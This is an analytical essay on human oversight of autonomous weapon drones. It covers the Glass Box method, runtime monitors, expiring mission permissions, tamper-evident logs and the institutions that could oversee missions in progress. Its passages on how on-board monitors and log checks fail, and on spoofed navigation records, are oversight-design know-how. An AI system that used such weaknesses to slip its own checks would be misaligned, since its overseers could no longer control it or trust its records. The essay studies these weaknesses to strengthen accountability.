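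A requirement is useful only if someone can check it quickly and cheaply. Checking the 30 per cent rule takes data on one applicant, while checking that similar applicants get similar decisions takes data on many. Requirements can also be too tight. If mortgage interest is capped at 1.5 times the central bank's rate, lenders can charge up to 6 per cent when that rate is 4 per cent, but no interest when it is zero.

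### The method on the nine blocks

Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum (2021), in *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment*, adapted the method to drones. They applied norms to the operators as well as the machine, so a norm might require someone to approve the flight. They treated the drone as a closed box because manufacturers often keep their software secret and the people who rely on the checks may lack the training to understand it.

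They then placed the stages on the nine-block framework and added a review stage.

| Layer | Before: interpretation | During: observation | After: review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governance | People settle the values (block 1) | Someone monitors the drone's behaviour (block 2) | A forum demands an account (block 3) |
| Socio-technical | People derive norms (block 4) | Closed box (block 5) | An actor answers for the conduct (block 6) |
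| Technical | Engineers write requirements (block 7) | Someone verifies the behaviour (block 8) | The conduct under review (block 9) |

Verdiesen and colleagues suggest that the method "could solve" the gaps in blocks 2 and 5. But they assume that nobody can communicate with the drone in flight, so nobody can do the monitoring in block 2 during that time. In their model, staff check the flight after the drone lands.

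The table is more accurate if the period in question is the whole mission rather than each flight, since staff who study each night's flight path the next morning are monitoring the drone during the mission. *Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework to Ensure Accountability over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, 2022) again places observation during deployment, which is correct here only if deployment means the whole mission.

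The dissertation's version of the table also names the drone as the actor in block 6. This doesn't fit Bovens's definition of accountability, so the officer who planned the flight would be a better entry.

### A surveillance flight as a Petri net

To show that the method could work in practice, Verdiesen and colleagues modelled the flight of an unarmed surveillance drone. Verdiesen says they left out weapons because some of the researchers were uncomfortable working on an armed system. They took three norms from Dutch military practice: the drone must stay inside its area of operation, keep out of a restricted zone, and avoid a place where an enemy could interfere with its electronics.

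They wrote the model in Coloured Petri Nets. A Petri net is a diagram of a process. Circles stand for conditions, such as "map available", and boxes stand for events, such as "calculate the flight path". A token in a circle means the condition holds. An event can happen only when every circle leading into it contains a token. When it does, it removes those tokens and puts new ones in the circles that follow. In a coloured net, the tokens also carry data, such as the coordinates of the restricted zone. *Coloured Petri Nets and CPN Tools for Modelling and Validation* recommends the language for systems in which several activities run at once and have to communicate and wait for one another.

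The process before the flight has five steps:

1. Planners check that they have a map and that the weather is suitable. If not, they request a map or replan the mission.
2. They check that they have the details of the area, the restricted zone and the electronic threat, and request anything that is missing.
3. They calculate the flight path.
4. Someone approves the mission or sends it back until planners have dealt with the objection.
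5. Planners request a drone, which flies the mission and then becomes available for another.

The loops prevent the planners from forgetting a condition. If nobody has supplied the area's boundaries, the net has no token for those boundaries and the process can't move on to a flight path.

After the landing, staff check by hand whether the drone obeyed the three norms and, in parallel, whether it kept to its planned path. They put both results, good or bad, in a debrief report. If the path showed that the drone had cut across a corner of the restricted zone for 40 seconds, staff would record the violation and planners could leave a wider margin next time, but nothing in the model would have turned the drone back.

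The model shows that people can set criteria before a flight and compare the results with them afterwards, but not that this procedure catches violations in practice. Verdiesen did not carry out either of the two evaluations she describes, which are having software explore every state the process can reach and asking experts in military drone operations whether the model matches real procedures. Verdiesen and colleagues call the model a toy example but also write that such a process can "guarantee" human oversight. That claim is too strong, because a model of a procedure cannot show that staff will follow it or that the drone will record its path correctly. For example, an enemy could send false navigation signals that make the drone record a path it never flew.

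The three norms are also unusually easy to check because they concern only the drone's position. An armed patrol drone would need a norm such as "attack only trucks that carry rocket launchers". Staff would have to find out what was on a truck the drone had just destroyed to check that norm. The most important norms for an attack may therefore be the hardest to check quickly and with little effort.

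The model also depends on the drone returning. Many attack drones fly into their targets, and investigators of the petrol station attack in Zaporizhzhia had to work from wreckage. A force that uses such drones needs another source of evidence, such as video from a second drone.

### Asking experts about values

The flight model was based on existing military norms and did not include the step of settling values. Verdiesen studied this step separately, in work first published in 2022. She invited 33 experts on autonomous weapons; 14 took part and 12 gave usable results. They came from the Dutch defence ministry, research, policy and industry, with one from a non-governmental organisation.

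The experts considered the drone guarding soldiers on a road while people hid behind a rock. They listed an advantage and a disadvantage of each option and ranked the options from most to least acceptable. Then they marked the values they thought were relevant, discussed them online in two groups and ranked the options again. Verdiesen combined the rankings with a Borda count, which adds up each option's positions.

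| Option | What the drone does | Rank before discussion | Rank after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Recognises weapons aimed at the soldiers and warns them | 1 | 1 |
| B | Recognises the weapons and asks permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
| C | Recognises the weapons and attacks | 4 | 5 |
| D | Also identifies three members of an opposing group with 99 per cent confidence, and attacks | 5 | 4 |
| E | Makes the same identification and asks the commander's permission | 3 | 3 |
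| F | None of these options is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

Only C and D swapped places. Verdiesen concludes that discussing values changes how acceptable people find the options, but the swap is weak evidence for that. No comparison group ranked the options twice without a discussion, and most participants said they had not changed their order or had not meant to. If C and D were only one point apart, a single participant who swapped them would have reversed their order.

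Verdiesen argues that 12 participants are enough because they were specialists answering a narrow question. A sample that small is reasonable for finding out which considerations specialists raise, but not for measuring a change in their preferences. The answers also cannot represent the views of people who live near such roads.

The experts' three favourite options did not change. All three require contact with the drone, either so that it can warn the soldiers or so that someone can approve the attack, but the flight model assumes that such contact is impossible. The experts ranked rejecting every option last, so as a group they did not oppose all use of the weapon.

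Participants chose relevant values from a list that included safety, proportionality and accountability. When Verdiesen asked what was missing, their answers included distinction, necessity and precaution, all basic principles of the law of armed conflict. A list without distinction, the duty to tell fighters from civilians, would be a poor basis for a weapon's requirements. Verdiesen did not turn the chosen values into norms, so the study and the flight model remain unconnected.

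### The 99 per cent threshold

The experts also disagreed about the 99 per cent figure. A computer vision specialist thought it too uncertain, while military participants took it as a sign that the system was more reliable.

Option D is the basis for Verdiesen's example of the drone that attacked three people because its software compared only their average score with the threshold:

(97 + 100 + 100) ÷ 3 = 297 ÷ 3 = 99

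If the software had tested each person separately, the one at 97 per cent would have failed. A requirement to identify "all three persons" with 99 per cent confidence could mean either test, so the mistake arose when people turned a norm into a requirement.

Averaging confidence across a group becomes more dangerous as the group grows. If the software is 100 per cent confident about all but one person in a group of *n*, its confidence about that person can be as low as 100 − *n* per cent and the group will still pass. That is 97 per cent in a group of three, 90 per cent in a group of ten and 50 per cent in a group of 50.

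A separate test for each person would prevent this, but it might not reduce the total number of mistakes. If the percentages are accurate probabilities, three people at 97, 100 and 100 per cent give an expected 0.03 mistaken identifications, and so do three people at 99 per cent each. Only the second group passes the individual test. In the first group one person bears the whole risk, so the choice of test depends partly on what people think is fair. That is a good reason to make the choice openly, as the Glass Box method requires. The software also needs separate tests to check whether its confidence matches how often it is right.

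The outside auditors in the example find the cause by studying the weapon's technical requirements, not just its inputs and outputs. Testers could have found the fault earlier from inputs and outputs alone, by giving the software three faces that it recognised with 97, 100 and 100 per cent confidence and checking whether it would attack.

### Carrying a finding into the next mission

An audit helps the next group of people only if someone corrects the software. Verdiesen connects the review to later planning with a five-part feedback system taken from a 2014 publication by Gigler and colleagues, who based it on existing research and the World Bank's experience collecting feedback from citizens.

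| Part | What it settles | In the 99 per cent example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | What the feedback should achieve | Correct the requirement before the weapon flies again |
| People | Who gives feedback and who acts on it | Defence staff and outside auditors report the fault, and a weapon review committee checks the correction |
| Process | The steps and how often they happen | Damage assessment, audit, software change and a new legal review |
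| Tools | How people collect and share information | Computer systems for the investigation and the changes |
| Environment | The institutions and social norms around the process | The ministry, the auditors and the manufacturer |

This is useful because it makes particular people responsible for acting on a finding, whereas Dutch mission evaluations often have no effect on the next mandate. But it sets no deadline. Verdiesen argues that the timing depends on whether a parliament, a court, an auditor or a professional body is investigating. If a force flies ten drones with the same software every night and the audit takes 30 days, the drones would make 300 flights with the faulty threshold unless someone grounded them. A rule that grounds every drone with that software as soon as staff suspect such a fault would prevent this.

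The original system included complaints as a type of feedback. Verdiesen drops them because they come from users and customers, and she also excludes public pressure because it involves no formal judgement or sanctions. Yet the relatives of someone killed by mistake may be the first to know, and they do not depend on the force for information. Her recommendation to include citizen groups and representatives of vulnerable people in the review could partly make up for these exclusions. She acknowledges that her version still needs validation.

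### What the checks close

The Glass Box method strengthens oversight before and after use. People have to state the limits they set, someone has to approve the flight, and a forum receives a report that it can question. If someone outside the unit reads these reports between flights, the method also provides some oversight during the mission.

It provides no human oversight during a flight, when people can neither see a violation as it happens nor intervene. The dissertation still calls adding a governance instrument to block 2 "crucial" future work.

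Checks before and after a mission are a much better substitute for contact during it when the drone carries only a camera than when it is armed, because the damage is easier to repair. If a surveillance drone strays over a village, staff can delete the pictures and change the next route. A review held after an armed drone attacks the wrong person can help protect other people, but it can't undo the harm to the victim.

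The method could include checks in flight. Aler Tubella and colleagues allow for monitoring inputs and outputs while a system runs, and Verdiesen and colleagues would add norms for the flight if a communication link were available. Without a link, the checks would have to run on board the drone.

### Monitors on board

An on-board monitor is a program or device that compares a drone's behaviour with its requirements during flight. It belongs in block 8, the weapon's own feedback mechanism. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes monitoring from enforcement, which also intervenes to correct a deviation. A monitor that can only raise an alarm is of little use if nobody can receive it.

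*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots and other AI systems with bodies, lists what designers should specify for each condition they monitor. For the patrol drone's search area, the list might look like this:

- **Assumption:** the drone is inside its permitted area.
- **Signal and update rate:** the drone's position, once a second.
- **Threshold:** 150 metres from the boundary.
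- **Response and deadline:** turn back before crossing it.
- **Authority:** the officer who must review the event after landing.

The threshold has to be far enough inside the boundary for the drone to turn back before crossing it. At 30 metres per second, the drone can travel 30 metres between position checks made one second apart. If it needs another 100 metres to turn and its position may be wrong by 20 metres, the monitor has to act 150 metres before the boundary. In a square of 2 by 2 kilometres, this margin leaves 72 per cent of the area for normal flight.

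Monitors can also respond to gradual changes. Repeated route changes or growing uncertainty may show that a drone is close to failing before it breaks any single limit, and a cautious design would then send it home.

But *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that monitors can also fail because of stale information, wrong thresholds or conditions that nobody thought to monitor. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) adds that a monitor is valid only under certain assumptions about how the machine moves, what it can sense, how quickly it reacts and what it can change. The paper lists verifying such monitors as an open research problem and suggests deliberately causing violations and measuring the response.

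The table compares on-board checks with checks after landing for four problems that the patrol drone or the guard drone might have.

| Problem | On-board monitor | Check after landing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wind pushes the drone towards the edge of its area | Can turn it back if the position data are correct | Can show that it left the area |
| Software averages the confidence for a group | Can block the attack if it tests each person separately | Can find the fault after the attack |
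| Software is 99.9 per cent confident that a shovel is a rifle | Probably misses the mistake if it relies on the same software | May find the mistake on video |
| A ceasefire begins during the flight | Cannot know about it without a link | Can show that the attack came too late |

A monitor works best for limits that people can express as numbers and that the drone can measure independently. To catch the averaging fault, a different team should write the monitor from the original norm, because a monitor based on the faulty requirement would repeat the mistake. In the shovel case, the monitor would need evidence from another source, such as a second sensor, and even that might not be enough.

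Current monitoring practice relies heavily on human operators. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) surveyed developers, 34 of whom answered questions about monitoring. The most common method was to check whether values stayed within set ranges (29 per cent). When a system broke a rule, the most common responses were to notify a human operator (30 per cent) and to hand over control to one (20 per cent). Neither response works for a drone that nobody can contact. The survey covered autonomous systems in general, so weapon developers may do things differently.

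### Permission that runs out

A drone can also carry permission to act that expires unless someone renews it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes hardware that enforces a mission plan. Staff would turn the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the plan into instructions the machine can execute, and a legal officer would review them. When the drone is out of contact, its authority to carry out the mission ends at the limits set in the plan.

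This could close the gap in the ICRC's wording, under which the patrol drone might keep searching for almost three hours after an enemy jammed it. In that time it could fly 306 kilometres. If its permission to attack expired after five minutes without contact, it would fly only 9 kilometres before then. But the design lets the people who write the plan set the limit, and they could choose three hours.

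The drone could then stop attacking and fly home, land, or destroy itself. Flying home seems safest over a road that civilians use, because an exploding drone could hurt people below. Self-destruction might be better if an enemy could capture the drone and use its weapon.

The design can require some kinds of attack to pass several legal checks, each run separately and belonging to a different officer, so that one officer's mistake would be less likely to allow an unlawful attack. Because these checks have to work as fast as the machine, they would apply rules the officers had approved earlier, not the officers' judgement of the scene. The design's developers illustrate it with a fictional rescue drone and leave lethal weapons to a later paper. Their example therefore shows how such limits could work, but not how well they would work in combat.

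### Records that the unit cannot quietly change

A reliable log would help a forum check an officer's account of an attack that no institution had watched. It would need to record the drone's position, its video, the limits its officer entered, the software version and the software's confidence for each person. If it recorded only the group's average confidence, investigators would see 99 per cent and might miss the person at 97.

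One common log design gives each entry a digital fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes entry 40, its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one used in entry 41. But someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint or delete the final entries. Signing the entries with a key that the unit cannot access makes rewriting much harder, and giving an outsider a copy of the latest fingerprint makes missing entries detectable.

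*AUDITA* (2026), which concerns failures involving several autonomous systems, builds on an earlier method called PeerReview, in which computers record all their messages in signed logs and witnesses audit them. PeerReview guarantees that auditors can prove which computer caused a fault they have detected, and that a computer that worked correctly can be cleared of a false accusation. The second guarantee would help an officer who had entered the right limits into a drone whose software ignored them.

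An unaltered log may still be wrong, because a faulty sensor can feed it false data. Investigators also need to know that the expected equipment and software produced the log. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an ordinary AI log to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew, and proposes adding something closer to a flight recorder, which a manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens. Separate hardware would confirm which platform wrote the log, while the log would record who authorised an action and why.

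*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), a paper on audit records for AI, cautions that logging can support oversight but does not fulfil oversight duties by itself. Someone still has to read the patrol drone's log and be able to act on it. The log also has to survive the flight. A drone that explodes on its target would probably destroy its recorder, so the unit would have to receive the data by radio while the link lasted or film the attack from another aircraft.

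## Who could oversee an operation while it is under way

Block 2 of the nine-block framework has no entry for someone outside the unit who would read the patrol drone's log and act on it. Several existing institutions could do part of this work, but nearly all are too slow to affect a single flight.

### What an overseer would need

Someone overseeing the patrol drone would need:

- access to the drone's limits, video and log while the mission continues, without depending on the unit's commander for them;
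- independence from that commander, who approved the flights and has reason to defend them;
- enough knowledge of the weapon, the law and the area to recognise a mistake;
- the power to halt the flights, or at least to refer a problem to someone who can.

It is hard to find one person who has all four. An officer in the command post sees the most but works for the commander, while a judge is independent but may not see the video for years.

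Erika de Wet, in *Holding International Institutions Accountable*, sorts oversight into three forms by the overseer's relationship to the body it oversees. In vertical oversight, a parent body supervises one below it and may criticise or overrule it, as Interpol's Executive Committee can overrule its Secretariat. In horizontal oversight, campaign groups or the public examine what an institution does without being its superior, and usually their only sanction is public criticism. In intermediate oversight, an independent body checks an institution on behalf of a higher authority and reports to that authority. For example, the World Bank's integrity department investigates fraud with full access to the bank's records and reports directly to the bank's president.

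A defence minister who checks on a commander would exercise vertical oversight. An inspectorate that reported to the minister but was outside the chain of command would provide intermediate oversight, and a group that counts civilian deaths would provide horizontal oversight.

A higher rank does not guarantee independence. The UN committee that listed people for sanctions over links to Al-Qaeda and the Taliban reported to the Security Council, but the same states sat on both bodies, so De Wet calls this self-reporting. She also limits oversight to past conduct, so her categories help classify possible overseers but do not show whether any of these could act during a flight.

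### Legal advisers and inspectors

Legal advisers already take part in NATO's targeting process. An adviser in the command post could watch the drone's video and warn the commander as soon as a bus appeared. But the adviser belongs to the same force, and the commander makes the decision. Giving the adviser a separate line to a senior lawyer at the ministry would help, because a commander who rejected the advice would know that the lawyer might hear about it before the next flight.

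A ministry inspectorate could be more independent if its staff did not answer to operational commanders. An inspector at the base could read each night's log before the next take-off. If the inspector had time to check only one flight in ten, chosen at random, a fault present on every flight would have a 35 per cent chance of going unnoticed for ten nights and a 4 per cent chance of going unnoticed for 30. Sampling would therefore work reasonably well for finding recurring software faults but poorly for finding a single unlawful strike.

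Governments would have to protect this independence. *Horizontal Accountability in Intergovernmental Organizations* (2008) argues that the internal oversight offices of many international organisations were too dependent on the administrators they oversaw, partly because states and officials had deliberately weakened them.

Ministries can also be slow. In a 2026 letter, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Completion of internal investigation into the use of force in Mosul*, the Dutch defence minister told parliament that an investigation into an incident of March 2016 was complete. The investigation may have started late, but an inspectorate that took anything like ten years would finish too late to help during a mission.

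### Prosecutors who receive reports

In the Netherlands, the armed forces routinely report their use of force to the public prosecution service, which is independent of the defence ministry. Bas van Hoek, a Dutch military lawyer, calls this arrangement fairly unique in an interview published by D-ITP (2026). The forces send these reports during the mission, so prosecutors can start asking questions before it ends. This is independent oversight during a mission, but prosecutors hear about a strike only after it has happened. Their main power is to investigate and prosecute people, which does not correct faulty software in a drone.

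Van Hoek's doctoral thesis, *It Takes Two to Tango* (2026), concludes that parts of the Dutch system are inadequately designed. Dutch legislation regulates when troops may deploy and what force they may use, but oversight of that force rests on policy documents. His recommendations, quoted in a Global Military Justice Reform blog post also titled *It Takes Two to Tango* (2026), include a legal basis for the prosecutors' fact-finding and an agreement between the prosecutors and the ministry on how to cooperate.

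Van Hoek also thinks prosecutors should do less in some cases. Human rights law requires an investigation whenever the state uses force, while under the law of armed conflict force is expected and does not require an investigation each time. He would therefore let the ministry lead after fighting in an armed conflict, unless there is an immediate suspicion that someone broke the rules of engagement. Prosecutors would lead after, for example, an operation against pirates. He argues that prosecutors could not keep investigating every use of weapons that harmed civilians if the Netherlands had to fight a large war on Europe's eastern border.

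This is a serious practical problem, but a force would probably use autonomous weapons most in a large war. If prosecutors stepped back, the independent check would be weakest in such a war. As a compromise, they could keep receiving every report and look for patterns, such as one software version that repeatedly hits farm trucks, without fully investigating each strike.

An overseer could also preserve evidence for later. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Investigation into suspected civilian casualties* describes a 2007 attack on a residential complex in Afghanistan's Chora valley. In 2022 a court ruled that the state could not sufficiently show that the complex had been a legitimate military target. That question might have been easier to settle if someone independent had collected the records at the time.

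### Weapon reviews between missions

Verdiesen suggests that the committees that conduct weapon reviews under Article 36 could follow up on investigation findings and check a weapon again before its next use. She lists nine countries that have a review procedure, including Germany, Sweden and the United States. The procedures differ, and in the Netherlands a working group carries out the review as part of a three-step process run by an advisory commission.

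States mostly conduct these reviews when they develop, buy or adopt a new weapon. Verdiesen wants more frequent reviews for autonomous weapons and an international standard for conducting them, but does not say how often they should happen. A fixed schedule may not work well, because the drone's software could change the day after a review. It would be safer to require a new review whenever an update changes what the drone recognises as a target, a force moves the drone to a different kind of area, or a strike departs from the criteria. An update to the drone's maps might need only a brief check.

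Such a committee would understand the weapon well, and it could ground every drone with the same faulty software if the ministry gave it that power. Its independence would depend on who sat on it. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) deals with weapons that choose their own targets in computer networks. It proposes that every review panel include an independent expert on AI governance and a specialist in the law of war. States would deposit the findings with the ICRC within 90 days of the weapon being ready for use, so the findings could arrive halfway through the 180-day patrol mission, after 90 flights had ended.

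### Parliaments and the 72-hour notice

Parliaments can question a government about an ongoing mission. For example, the Dutch House of Representatives (2025) reports that its intelligence committee regularly asked about the secret services' investigations into China. Airwars (2024), a group that documents civilian harm, published recommendations calling for detailed statistics on lethal force to be released at least once a month. Six sets of figures during the patrol mission might show a rise in strikes, but probably not its cause.

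*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster process for offensive autonomous cyber weapons that could affect civilian infrastructure. Within 72 hours of authorising one, the government would have to notify a legislative committee that is allowed to see secret material. The notice would confirm who was responsible and that someone had assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate. It would also describe the range of targets and the foreseeable side effects, but would not include the secret evidence. The committee could then privately question the technical staff behind the review and publish a summary with the secrets removed.

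The questioning is meant to prevent empty paperwork, because officials would find it harder to keep up a false account under repeated questions than to write a reassuring notice. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that legislators often neglect such laborious checking, and know of no direct test of whether a dated notice would change that.

How useful the same rule would be for the patrol drone depends on what counts as an authorisation. If an officer authorised the whole mission at once, the notice would arrive by the end of the third day, with 177 days left. If an officer authorised each three-hour flight at take-off, the notice could arrive 69 hours after the drone had landed, by which time it would have made two more flights.

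Malik and colleagues compared six legislative bodies and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. Most of the others can see secret material but may not examine particular operations in progress. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a political bargain in which governments shared secrets on the understanding that legislators would not second-guess operations under way.

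| Legislative body | Main obstacle to receiving the notice |
| --- | --- |
| US intelligence committees | None for covert action, but military cyber operations generally fall under other rules |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | The committee and the prime minister must both agree that the matter is not part of an ongoing operation |
| Australian intelligence committee | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or planned |
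| French intelligence delegation | The law excludes ongoing operations and the government's instructions about them |
| German oversight panel | It oversees three intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units |
| Indian defence committee | It has no legal right to secret operational briefings |

Malik and colleagues use Canada, which is not among the six countries, as a model for reform. A Canadian minister can block the intelligence committee from reviewing an ongoing activity if the review would be harmful, but must give reasons, and the block ends when the activity does. They would add a duty to notify the committee when an activity starts, so that it would have a record even if it had to wait to examine it.

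The researchers based the comparison on their own reading of the laws, then checked it with three instances of a language model. The model's answers matched theirs exactly on only 53 per cent of the entries, but led to the same conclusion that just one body could clearly receive the notice. This is weak confirmation, since instances of the same kind of model may misread a law in the same way.

The result may also not apply to armed drones. Five of the six bodies deal mainly with intelligence, whereas a defence committee might oversee an army's drones. Malik and colleagues point to an American law that gives the defence secretary 48 hours to notify the congressional defence committees of certain sensitive operations, mainly those to kill or capture particular people. The law probably wouldn't cover a drone that hunts for a type of truck, but it shows that a legislature can demand prompt notice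 of individual military operations.

### Auditors and international bodies

Outside auditors are well placed to find problems across many weapons because they could compare logs from hundreds of flights. The US Government Accountability Office has already asked officials whether anyone will monitor their military AI projects after deployment. Auditors could also report to parliament during a long mission, but they usually can't order a commander to change anything. De Wet describes a similar limit at the World Bank, where a private firm audits the accounts and the only sanction is publication of its report.

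An international body would be the most independent of the state using the weapon, though not necessarily of its allies or enemies. But it would have the most trouble getting access. The coming Geneva talks could in principle create such a body. A modest version could check that each state reviews its weapons and acts on the results. If the states that use the weapons also ran the body, it could end up like the UN sanctions committee, in which governments largely reported to themselves.

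### A Dutch overseer that can stop secret operations

The closest existing model for a stronger overseer comes from intelligence work. The CTIVD independently oversees the two Dutch secret services, one of which is military. Its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), describes direct access to the services' relevant information and systems. Their staff must answer the CTIVD's questions, under oath if necessary.

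A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 gave the CTIVD more power over investigations into countries with offensive cyber programmes. The Dutch government's letter to parliament, *Tijdelijke regels inzake specifieke wettelijke voorzieningen voor het uitvoeren van onderzoeken* (2024), explains that the CTIVD can immediately stop the use of certain powers during an operation and have the resulting data destroyed. The CTIVD therefore meets all four needs, though it oversees spying rather than weapons.

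The CTIVD had 20 full-time posts and permission for ten more, but told ministers that it lacked the staff, offices and computer systems to start overseeing the new law in July 2024. It did not want to work for long in the building of a service it oversaw. Ministers let the law take effect anyway but delayed the use of some powers. The CTIVD began binding oversight of parts of the hacking power in October 2025, 15 months later. A military overseer would probably need even more preparation, because its inspectors might have to work at bases abroad.

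### Secrecy, speed and command

Armed forces have good reasons to keep current operations secret, since an enemy that learned the search area could move its launchers elsewhere. They may also hold intelligence from allies who object to outsiders seeing it. Using inspectors with security clearance would partly solve these problems. The CTIVD handles state secrets and still criticises the services in public. According to Bits of Freedom's *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven't gotten their processes in order* (2026), the CTIVD found that the services were breaking the law on large datasets, and it made 13 recommendations. When it cannot publish a finding, it informs ministers and a parliamentary committee in confidence.

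The CTIVD has even examined targeting, and its *Publication of the Review report on contributions of the MIVD to targeting* (2017) concluded that the military intelligence service had paid too little attention in its policy to the risk that its intelligence would contribute to unlawful force.

Delaying inspectors' access to the data would protect secrets better but make the oversight less useful. If a fault appeared on the first night and inspectors received the data a day later, the drone might repeat it once. If they had to wait until the mission ended, the drone could repeat it on the 179 remaining flights.

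Speed is a harder problem. about:intel's *The Dutch Temporary Cyber Act* reports that the Dutch intelligence services blamed the oversight system for slowing them down. In response, the temporary law replaced independent approval before some operations with binding oversight during and after them. A force could likewise start a drone flight without waiting for an inspector, who could still stop later flights. But this works better for spying, because an overseer can have wrongly collected data deleted but cannot reverse a strike.

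Commanders could also object that an outsider with the power to give orders would undermine unity of command, the principle that one person directs a force. If an inspector grounded a drone guarding soldiers on a road, they might be left exposed. Giving inspectors power over a type of weapon rather than single strikes would be safer. They could ask the minister, who already stands above the commander, to ground every drone with a particular fault once the soldiers had other protection. A minister who refused could be required to give written reasons, as in Canada. This would protect the chain of command, but a faulty drone might fly at least once more before the minister decided.

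Soldiers may also resist oversight because they fear prosecution. Van Hoek recalls that after Dutch prosecutors charged a soldier over the killing of an Iraqi man, colleagues became anxious about using their weapons at all. He recommends studying whether the armed forces could adopt a "just culture", in which people can report honest mistakes without punishment. Inspectors who mainly looked for faults in weapons and procedures might get franker answers. They would still have to refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, so they could not promise soldiers complete protection.

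### Who could act before the drone lands

The table shows when each candidate could act if it had suitable access. De Wet's forms fit some of them only loosely.

| Candidate | Form of oversight | During the mission | While the drone is in the air |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal adviser | Internal advice, with little independence | Can object to the next flight | Can warn the commander if there is live video |
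| Ministry inspectorate | Intermediate | Can check logs and seek a halt between flights | Only from the command post, with live data |
| Prosecutors | Close to intermediate | Can investigate a reported strike | No |
| Weapon review committee | Vertical or intermediate | Can re-examine a weapon and, if empowered, ground it | No |
| Parliamentary committee | Vertical, over the government | Can question ministers | No |
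| Outside auditors | Intermediate | Can report patterns across flights | No |
| International body | Depends on its treaty | Could check reviews and receive reports | Very unlikely |

Even an inspector in the command post could rarely stop a single attack. In the earlier example, the officer had ten seconds to call off the drone and only one to spare, so there was no time to consult anyone. If the drone had no data link, neither the officer nor the inspector could contact it.

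The inspector would be more useful watching the officer than the truck. During a three-hour flight, the inspector could notice that the officer had ten drones to supervise, had stopped checking the software's choices or had lost the video feed. The inspector could press the commander to recall the drones that were still in contact and hold back the next launch. This would come close to filling a gap Verdiesen finds in block 2, which lacks an institution that can check whether the people in block 5 are really supervising the weapon.
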